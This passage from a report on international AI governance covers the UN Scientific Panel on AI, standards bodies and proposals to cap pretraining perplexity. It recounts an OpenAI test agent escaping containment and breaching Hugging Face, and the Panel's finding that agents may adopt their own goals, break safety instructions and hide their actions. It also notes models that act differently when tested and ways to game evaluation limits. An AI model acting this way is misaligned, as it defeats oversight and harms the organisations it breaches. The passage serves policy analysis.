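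The Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026 because the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

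The American vote did not stop the Panel, and two researchers from the United States took their seats on it. An assessment needs very little consent because it relies mostly on work that others have published. American opposition may matter more when the Panel wants something that only the US government or an American company can provide.

### A first report in under four months

The 40 members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report represents a "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point.

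The central warning on the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. According to the report, the companies that build frontier models also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Nobody can guarantee that an AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, will follow its instructions. The members describe an "evidence dilemma", in which clear evidence of a harm may come too late for governments to prevent it.

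The report also measures how concentrated the industry is. In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable models. AI developers serve only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 spoken languages well. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

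For a government without its own AI experts, the most useful passages may be those that report conflicting evidence. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Economic forecasts differ even more. In a cautious one, AI adds less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while in a scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. A finance minister who heard only one of these figures would be badly informed, and lobbyists have little reason to supply the others.

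The members also drew on individual experiments. In a 2025 trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, and a tutoring version that gave hints raised them by 127 per cent. On a later test, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had AI help. The hints in the tutoring version reduced this harm. An education ministry could use that result when choosing which product to buy.

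Specialists would have known most of this already. The Panel's contribution was to get experts from 37 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States, to put their names to a common account. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the degree of scientific consensus they reached in a very short time. Critics have objected more to how the experts framed the findings than to the findings themselves.

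The report still went out of date quickly. It listed a best score of 88 per cent on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, up from 19 per cent in January 2025. By September, Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared even the hardest tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

The Panel's mandate allows it to inform policy but not prescribe it, and its members did not always keep to that. They wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Because the UN appointed them, they are not the most neutral judges of whether it should host such a platform.

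In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026), Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, rejects the idea that the Panel's work is "non-political". He points out that how a country should build computing capacity or attract private investment is a political question. He credits the Panel with confronting the concentration of power more directly than earlier UN documents on AI. But in his view the Panel treats exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and recommends no reform that would redistribute control. Recommending such a reform would have exceeded the Panel's mandate, so his objection is partly to the mandate itself. Still, he is right that choosing which problems to describe is political, even when the descriptions are accurate.

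### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

Between its yearly reports, the Panel can issue thematic briefs, and a 2026 security breach is a possible subject for one. From 11 to 13 July, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to notice for days and that the FBI became involved. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face publicly disclosed that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and said it had no evidence of changes to its public models.

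The Panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, ten weeks after the breach. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

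The members' immediate lesson from the incident was that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity. They were more worried by a second lesson, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, safeguards designed today might fail against agents that understand and plan around them. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

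This was a successful test of speed. Bengio briefed the Security Council two days after publication, whereas an IPCC cycle would have delivered the finding in the 2030s. The brief also gave governments a definition and a simple account of causes, which they can apply to the next incident.

The speed meant less scrutiny, because the Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, as Oweke had noted in June. This matters more because the press release makes a strong claim, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One breach cannot establish that, even alongside the wider research on misaligned agents that the Panel cites.

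In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) think the Panel explained the incident badly. They ask why it chose this case first, and they argue that it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery that calls for computational fixes, overlooking ordinary corporate liability, which courts have long applied. Saxe, an expert whom Scientific American interviewed, partly supports them. He thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

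The Panel reported the security lapse, so its critics are mainly objecting to the emphasis. If a breach needs all three conditions, removing any one would have prevented it, and the environment was the one OpenAI could most easily have changed. Nobody yet knows how to train an agent that reliably has no unintended goals, so it makes sense for scientists to focus on that problem. But a government that wants to prevent a repeat this year would probably do better to make companies contain their tests properly and pay for the damage when they don't.

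### A second assessment with the same chair

Bengio also chairs an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report early in 2025. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), came out in February 2026, a month before the UN Scientific Panel first met. More than 100 experts contributed to its 220 pages. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the experts decided what to write.

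It is narrower than the UN report, covering only general-purpose AI and concentrating on capabilities, risks and safety, but it examines those areas in more depth. Bengio told *Transformer* that some concerns had been "only theoretical" until the previous year but now had empirical support, including early signs of deception and cheating by frontier models.

The two reports overlap a good deal. The UN report cites the International AI Safety Report on the evidence dilemma, on the finding that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill, and on how scattered AI governance is. Bengio and Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, worked on both. A government that finds the same warning in both reports should therefore not count them as independent confirmations.

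| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who has the last word on the text | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A bureau of scientists, mostly from nominees | Governments, line by line, for the summary | Every six to seven years |
| Ozone panels | Co-chairs whom the treaty's parties endorse | The authors | At least every four years |
| UN Scientific Panel | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | The Panel's members | Yearly, with briefs in between |
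| International AI Safety Report | The chair leads the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The chair and the writers | Yearly |

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended two different assessments. The UN would run a slow, broad process modeled on the IPCC, with governments closely involved, and an independent group of scientists would report every year on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific report under the UN might dilute the content on risk without gaining the political support that government involvement brings.

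UN members chose roughly the design that this warning described. The feared dilution has not happened so far, since the Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control. The fear about political support is harder to judge. The United States might have objected even more strongly to an IPCC for AI, because it would have given governments such as China's and Russia's a vote on every line. But the countries that voted for the Panel haven't committed themselves to its findings, so any of them can ignore the report without contradicting something it approved.

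Running both reports takes up scarce experts' time, but it also provides some insurance, because the General Assembly may end or change the UN Scientific Panel at its review in 2027, and the safety report depends on the continued interest of a few dozen mostly rich governments. Pouget and colleagues criticised the safety report's narrow membership, and noted that the British government had set the rules alone and given the chair full editorial control. The Irish adviser on the interim report objected to its tone as "excessively negative". The UN Panel has wider membership and covers benefits as well as risks, so it is better placed to answer the complaints about membership and tone.

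### Company employees, missing rules and a disputed definition

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay free of the industry's influence, since some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. He adds that industry money already pulls AI research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society.

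There are several safeguards against outside influence. The rule about shared employers limits each company to two seats. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. As UN experts, all members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. So far the text shows no obvious sign of company influence, and it has long passages criticizing concentrated power and developers who set their own safety tests.

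The ozone panels show that industry experts can be worth including. But members' declarations of interest protect readers only if readers can see them, and the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish them. Ukraine's complaint about a Russian bank shows that conflicts of interest aren't limited to American firms. Publishing the declarations and naming the members who drafted each chapter would take little effort.

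The same remedy would help with the Panel's rules. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary that sets rules for handling conflicts of interest, preparing reports and making decisions. Governments could not agree on comparable principles for the AI panel and, according to Oweke, adopted a vague resolution out of expediency. On the day of the appointments, Britain asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. In October, Tucker and colleagues still listed the Panel's "structural opacity" as one of their four complaints.

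Governments that write detailed procedures for the Panel can give themselves a veto, which is a good reason to leave the details to its members. But it doesn't justify keeping those rules private, because an outsider who doesn't know how the Panel treats dissent cannot tell whether "broad consensus" means that 39 members agreed or 25.

Another criticism concerns a single paragraph, the one that defines AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, follows the wording through four official texts:

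- In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy.
- In 2023, the OECD dropped both phrases and wrote of "explicit or implicit objectives".
- In 2024, the EU's AI Act kept the newer wording about objectives but restored the idea that autonomy is designed.
- In 2026, the Panel described AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or of who sets them.

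Eryk Salvaggio argues that this makes AI look as if nobody made it, and that governments that copy the definition will overlook the people responsible. He connects it to Bengio's concern about AI that acts in ways its designers don't expect. He thinks that concern serves the industry by advertising how powerful its products are.

The rest of the report answers part of this. It names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm in online persuasion, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval. It also notes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Bengio's motives don't matter here, since a warning can be both correct and useful to an advertiser. But Salvaggio is right that definitions spread between institutions, as one did from the OECD to the EU. A lawyer is more likely to copy one paragraph than to read the passages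 that qualify it. The Panel could fix this in its next annual report, due for the Dialogue in May 2027, by adding a clause saying that people build these systems and choose what to train them for.

Governments negotiate the OECD's text, and the OECD dropped "human-defined" from its definition more than two years before the Panel first met. More government control would therefore not have guaranteed a better definition.

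The most serious limitation is that companies hold much of the important data. The General Assembly told the Panel to synthesise "existing research" and gave it no power to demand documents, question engineers or examine a model. A climate scientist can check a temperature record from a public weather station, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the logs of an internal test unless the company agrees. Bengio's other report has the same limitation because it has relied on published sources. Pouget and colleagues proposed drawing more on companies' own data, but warned that commercial and legal concerns could influence what the companies share.

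The Panel can reduce the damage by stating what it was unable to find out. Its chapter on gaps in the evidence already does some of this, covering subjects from labour markets to how much AI really contributes to biological attacks. It could also list the measurements that companies hold and governments lack, which would give legislators specific disclosures to require. Incident reporting laws could provide some of the missing information.

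### Why choosing assessors differs from choosing research leaders

Running AI research would give scientists very different powers from serving on the Panel, so the Panel's appointment is a weak precedent for letting the UN choose who runs that research. It does show that 117 governments can agree on a list of scientists.

An assessor has no laboratory, budget or computing power to hand out, so the roughly 2,500 people who applied to the Panel unsuccessfully could carry on with their research. The leader of a research programme, by contrast, decides which projects get money, staff and chips, and a project that is turned down may never happen. States do appoint scientific directors together, at CERN for instance, but those states are also deciding how to spend their own money.

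A review panel and a research programme also need different kinds of groups. Forty people from 37 countries are more likely than five close colleagues to notice that a study covers only English speakers, or that a forecast assumes an American labour market. If panel members disagree, they can publish the disagreement, which is part of what governments asked for. A research programme has to commit to some ideas and abandon others. A limit of two people per nationality is sensible for a review panel, but it could break up the best available research team in a field where expertise is concentrated in a few places.

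An assessor's mistakes are also easier to catch than those of a body that directs research. Anyone can compare the report with the studies it cites, much as Salvaggio compared the definitions. A bad choice of research programme may go unnoticed for a decade, because nobody sees what the rejected programme would have found. If the Panel's members also directed research, they would be assessing their own work.

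The Panel could proceed without the American vote because it needed little from the United States. By contrast, a research director whom the General Assembly had appointed over American objections would need chips, and three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in the United States.

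## Setting norms and technical standards

Once governments broadly agree on what the risks are, they can try to agree on how officials and companies should behave. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, legally binding or not, such as that developers should test a model before releasing it. A technical standard is a precise, checkable specification, such as which tests to run and how to report the results. Most international norms and standards begin without legal force, and some acquire it later.

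### How a voluntary definition became law

In May 2019 the members of the OECD and six other countries adopted the OECD AI Principles as a recommendation that is not legally binding. It contains five principles for AI systems, on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, and five pieces of advice for governments. A month later G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it.

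The Principles are not binding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists them among the initiatives that many researchers consider insufficient, since many of these rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. But their definition of an AI system now has legal consequences in 27 countries.

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act defined AI systems by combining the OECD's phrase about "human-defined objectives" with a list of programming techniques that ran from machine learning to ordinary statistics. Critics complained that the list would cover simple software and would soon be out of date. In November 2023 OECD governments agreed on a new definition, in which an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. When EU negotiators settled the Act a month later, they dropped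 the list and used the OECD's new definition with small changes. A company whose software meets that definition can have duties under the Act, and for banned uses it risks a fine of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

No parliament had to ratify the OECD's definition before the drafters of the EU's AI Act could use it. At the time, 22 of the EU's 27 members also belonged to the OECD, so many of the same governments were involved in both negotiations, and the drafters could reuse wording that other officials had already debated. In 2024, the Council of Europe put a nearly identical definition in its AI convention, and Colorado's legislature put one in a state law. Each copy gives the next drafter another reason to use the same wording, because companies that sell in several places prefer a single definition.

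Countries copy definitions more easily than obligations or numerical thresholds, because accepting a definition doesn't require anyone to change what they do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports only above 10²⁶. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), so an American developer whose model falls between the two thresholds can have legal duties in Europe that the order would not have imposed at home.

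### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, took the more traditional route of writing a treaty. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Seven Council of Europe members, including Britain, signed that day, along with the United States, Israel and the EU. Canada, Japan and Switzerland were among those that signed in 2025.

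The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Biden administration signed it for the United States, but the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, has little reason to pursue ratification.

Governments that ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through other measures. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The convention does not cover defence or most research on systems that are not yet in use.

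Negotiators accepted these exits to secure a wide membership, since the United States and several other governments had wanted the convention to cover only the public sector. Parties must report regularly to a conference of the parties on what they have done, but the convention creates no inspectors, and no international court hears complaints under it. The EU plans to implement the convention mainly through the AI Act, so in Europe the binding convention may change less than the non-binding OECD definition did. It could matter more in a country that has no AI law and wants a template for one.

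### ISO, IEC and ITU

These texts lack the detail an engineer needs to decide how to measure a model's accuracy or what to record about its training data. Most of that detail comes from technical standards bodies.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, which vote on drafts and send experts, many of whom work for companies. The committee published a shared vocabulary for AI in 2022. In December 2023 it published ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible for them, how staff assess risks and which records they keep. An outside auditor can certify that a company complies with the standard.

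The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, so its members are governments, although companies also take part. Its AI standards focus on communications, such as AI in telephone networks and ways to trace synthetic video, and it separately coordinates radio spectrum use. Broadly, the OECD and the Council of Europe set the principles AI should respect, ISO and IEC write general methods for organisations, and ITU covers networks and media. These roles overlap. Governments that distrust industry often favour ITU, while Western governments and companies tend to favour ISO and IEC.

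Following these standards is voluntary until a government or a customer requires it. Trade law pushes governments towards requiring it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers relies heavily on international standards because governments are tempted to write rules that favour their own producers. The EU goes further with standards that European bodies write for the AI Act. Once the Commission officially lists such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked for the first of these standards by April 2025, but the European bodies missed the deadline.

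A certificate can also mislead. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common failures. In the first, the holder displays the symbol without doing what it stands for. In the second, the holder complies but the programme still doesn't achieve its goal. The second can happen with ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, because a well-run company with complete records can still release a dangerous model. But the paper also recommends basing certification on criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting the technical criteria as AI changes. A management standard goes out of date more slowly than a test of capabilities, which is a good reason to have one as long as nobody takes it as proof that a model is safe.

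### How aviation standards take hold

Standards change behaviour most when something valuable depends on them. At ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the process has five steps:

1. A government or an ICAO body proposes a standard. Specialists from governments and industry draft it, and ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a small group of experts, sends the draft to all member states for comment.
2. The ICAO Council, which consists of 36 elected states, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. It takes effect unless a majority of all the members register their disapproval, for which they usually have about three months. The path from the Commission's first review to the day the standard applies takes about two years.
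3. A state that cannot or will not comply has to notify ICAO of the "difference" between its own rules and the standard. ICAO publishes these differences.
4. ICAO audits each state's aviation authority. It checks whether the state has proper aviation laws and operating rules, and also whether officials apply them when they license crews or deal with safety problems. Auditors can flag a "Significant Safety Concern" if they doubt that a state can oversee its own airlines or airports.
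5. Other states decide what to do about a bad result.

The founding convention of 1944 commits states only to "collaborate in securing" uniform rules, not to obey each standard. The right to file differences lets a government opt out openly, so it has less reason to block a standard, or to adopt it and ignore it. Foreign regulators and airlines can read the published difference and take precautions.

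ICAO's members press one another to meet its standards, each acting under its own law. Trager and colleagues describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can keep their airlines out of the United States if they don't. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. A state can also act on a single concern. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that had taken off there crashed in the Sinai desert.

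ICAO helps states that lack the means to meet its standards. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. The audit would have been less useful without that help, because threatening a government does little good when it wants to comply but has no trained inspectors.

Trager and colleagues credit this system with a good record. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and the investigation of every crash also contributed, so the improvement was not due to the standards alone. But governments kept refining the standards for 75 years because all the major powers wanted the same thing.

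### Money-laundering reviews and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that governments can build similar pressure without a treaty. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations, most of them through regional sister bodies.

Officials from other countries carry out the reviews. They read the laws of the country under review, spend about two weeks there interviewing regulators and bankers, and give two sets of ratings. One set covers whether the country has the laws the recommendations call for. The other covers 11 outcomes that show whether the laws work, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers. The members then discuss and adopt the report. A country with poor results usually has a year to improve before the FATF considers putting it on the "grey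 list" of places under increased monitoring. A "black list" names the few countries the FATF regards as most dangerous, including North Korea and Iran.

The FATF cannot impose fines, but banks around the world check its lists. A bank that handles a payment from a grey-listed country will often ask for more documents, and may decline the business because of the extra work. Importers in the listed country then wait longer for their payments to clear, and they complain to their own government. The pressure works because most international payments pass through banks in a few financial centres whose governments belong to the FATF.

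According to the FATF's own figures, which Trager and colleagues cite, 76 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. These figures don't measure how far money laundering has fallen, which is hard to establish because nobody can count the transactions that criminals hide. The second set of ratings is important because a country can pass model laws to get off a list and then enforce them half-heartedly.

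Most of the countries on the FATF's lists had no seat when its members wrote the rules. The FATF has also grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, which makes the process harder to dismiss as members punishing outsiders. An AI body that borrowed the method would face the same suspicion and would need to show early that it would give a powerful member a bad review.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

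In 2023, Trager and colleagues, including researchers from Oxford and two Microsoft employees, proposed applying the same methods to civilian AI. A new International AI Organization would write minimum standards and certify "jurisdictions", meaning states and their regulators. It would leave oversight of companies to those regulators.

One sample standard would require each country to license frontier models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Possible thresholds suggested for it were 10²⁴ operations for a model and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre.

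Suppose a company in one country wants to train a model that reads medical scans, and hospitals in another country want to buy it.

The company plans to use 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the threshold, so it applies to its own regulator for a licence, describing the training data, the hardware and the planned safety tests. The regulator can check the plan with simple arithmetic. If the data centre has 2,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training should take about 43 days. If the chips are busy for three months, the company is either wasting computing or training something bigger than it declared.

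The international organisation examines the exporting country's regulator, never the model itself. It checks whether the country has a licensing law, whether the regulator's staff are competent, and whether they have ever refused anyone a licence. If the findings are satisfactory, it certifies the country.

By law, the importing country admits AI products only if every jurisdiction in their supply chain has a certificate. The seller documents where the company trained the model, and the sale goes ahead. Suppose a new government in the exporting country then dismisses half the regulator's staff. The organisation withdraws the country's certificate, the hospitals can no longer buy updates, and countries that make AI chips stop shipping them to the exporting country. The company has done nothing wrong, but it now has a strong reason to lobby its own government to restore the regulator.

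The importing country might want to keep buying anyway, since the product is good and punishing others is unpleasant. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest an optional rule that a country must enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Treaties usually fail at enforcement because every member waits for another to impose the penalty. Under this rule the penalty applies by default, and a government that wants to prevent it has to persuade the others to change the rules. But countries would be less willing to accept this version at the start, and it could collapse if one of the largest markets left.

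Certifying states has a practical advantage over inspecting companies. Governments that host leading developers don't want foreign officials to see how the best models work, and under this scheme their own regulators keep that knowledge. Small countries without a capable regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them. The drawback is that the organisation has to judge regulators partly on trust, and may even have to consider a standard that a leading country recommends without explaining the technical reason.

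An import rule is also much harder to enforce on software than on aircraft. A plane has to land somewhere, but an engineer in the importing country can download an open model and build a product on it without disclosing the model's origin. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and want export controls to adapt to it. The rule would work best on large companies that sell hosted services to hospitals, banks and governments, because they could lose their contracts, but it would do little to stop criminals from using copied models.

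The greater obstacle is political. The United States is one of the strictest enforcers of the common standards in aviation, but in AI it is the leading exporter and its government opposes global rules. If it stayed out, the import rule would require every member to give up American models, and few governments would do that to their own businesses. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of states could start first and expand later. That approach suits products that members can make themselves or buy from one another, but a group without the United States or China would have few alternatives to offer its members in frontier AI.

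### The proposal to cap perplexity

Any limit on AI capability also needs a number that regulators can check. Most treaty proposals use training compute, because chips are physical objects that officials can count. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The proposals acknowledge that such thresholds become outdated. If researchers make training ten times more efficient, a developer can use 10²³ operations to match a model that previously needed 10²⁴, and so stay under the threshold. One treaty draft would have governments review the threshold once a year, and other researchers want it revised every couple of months.

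In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring the result of training instead. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text. To score it, researchers show it text it has never seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each fragment that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss; lower is better for both. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

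Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models to an agreed degree. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later methods mainly harness it. He published OpenAI's scores on 22 November. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) for GPT-3.5, the 2022 model. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

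A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Perplexity does have advantages over compute. An employee of the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thought it much better than compute alone because it also reflects gains in efficiency. It can also show when the pace of progress changes. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven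 times as fast.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December with the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a report by a Japanese news site, gives Kaplan's figures. The index in the right-hand column is Anthropic's measure of overall capability.

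| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their index rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also warned that companies can shift the number by changing how they organise training or format the test. A company could, for instance, move much of its programming data from pretraining to a later stage. The loss on code would then look worse, although the finished product might write code just as well. A limit gives companies an incentive to do this, because they can stay under it by making their models look weak. That is far easier than getting a high score, which takes at least some skill.

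Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

Independent evidence is useful here because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier of these downloadable models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at best halve the speed of progress. That would be a large effect for a single rule, but the companies would still be approaching whatever the cap was meant to prevent.

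Kaplan would rather combine several measures: general capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company that moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning might stay within a limit on perplexity, but its capability index would still show the gains. Anthropic has begun to publish such figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says the company will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

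### What an international body could add

OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their models on their own private code, so nobody can compare their scores directly, only the trends. A neutral body could write one measuring procedure for all developers. It would need a large collection of text that no developer had seen, and would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly, since training on it would invalidate the measurement.

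The procedure would also have to account for the different ways models divide text into fragments, which it could do by scoring loss per character. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 fragments, with an average loss of 0.90 per fragment, and another splits it into 300 fragments, with an average of 0.80. The first model predicted the passage better, because its total loss is 225 against 240 for the second, even though its average per fragment is higher. The procedure would also need an agreed line between pretraining and what comes after it, or companies would draw the line wherever it suited them.

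ISO and IEC have experience with such measurement methods, but their usual pace would be too slow. If the loss of OpenAI's models kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would drop by about 0.31 in the two years that ICAO needs for a typical standard. That is more than the total drop from GPT-3.5 to the models that began solving open mathematical problems. The body would do better to set the method in the standard and let a smaller technical committee update the test text and thresholds every few months.

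The international body need not run the tests itself. Developers would be reluctant to hand unreleased models to an international secretariat, and their host governments even more so. National AI safety institutes could run the common procedure at home, and the international body could check that they had done it properly, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. The institutes might report only whether a model had crossed a limit, so companies would not have to show competitors exactly where they stand. Pachocki mentioned that concern when he published OpenAI's scores.

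Governments should decide where to set a limit, because that is a value judgement. Altman and Brockman themselves wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. A standards committee with many company employees on it should not make that choice and call it a technical threshold.

Companies could adopt a common measuring procedure voluntarily, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their curves, but developers in China and at Google would have to join them. This would not require a treaty, or even American consent to a limit. If the procedure proved hard to game, lawmakers could later copy it into statutes, as the EU did with the OECD's definition.

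## Testing, incident reports and inspection

A common measuring procedure helps only if testers in different countries get the same result from it. Comparing methods until they do is the least intrusive way for an international body to learn how AI systems behave, because testers can practise on models that anyone can download. Sharing incident reports is harder, because governments have to tell one another about failures that they or their companies would rather keep private. Inspection is harder still, because foreign officials come to a site to check whether its owner is keeping to an agreement.

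### Three joint tests

Governments founded a network of their AI safety institutes in November 2024 to compare tests. A year later the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its name no longer includes the word "safety", and neither do the names of the British and American institutes. The ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

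| Joint test | Who took part | Models | What the models had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
| June 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Respond safely to risky prompts in ten languages |
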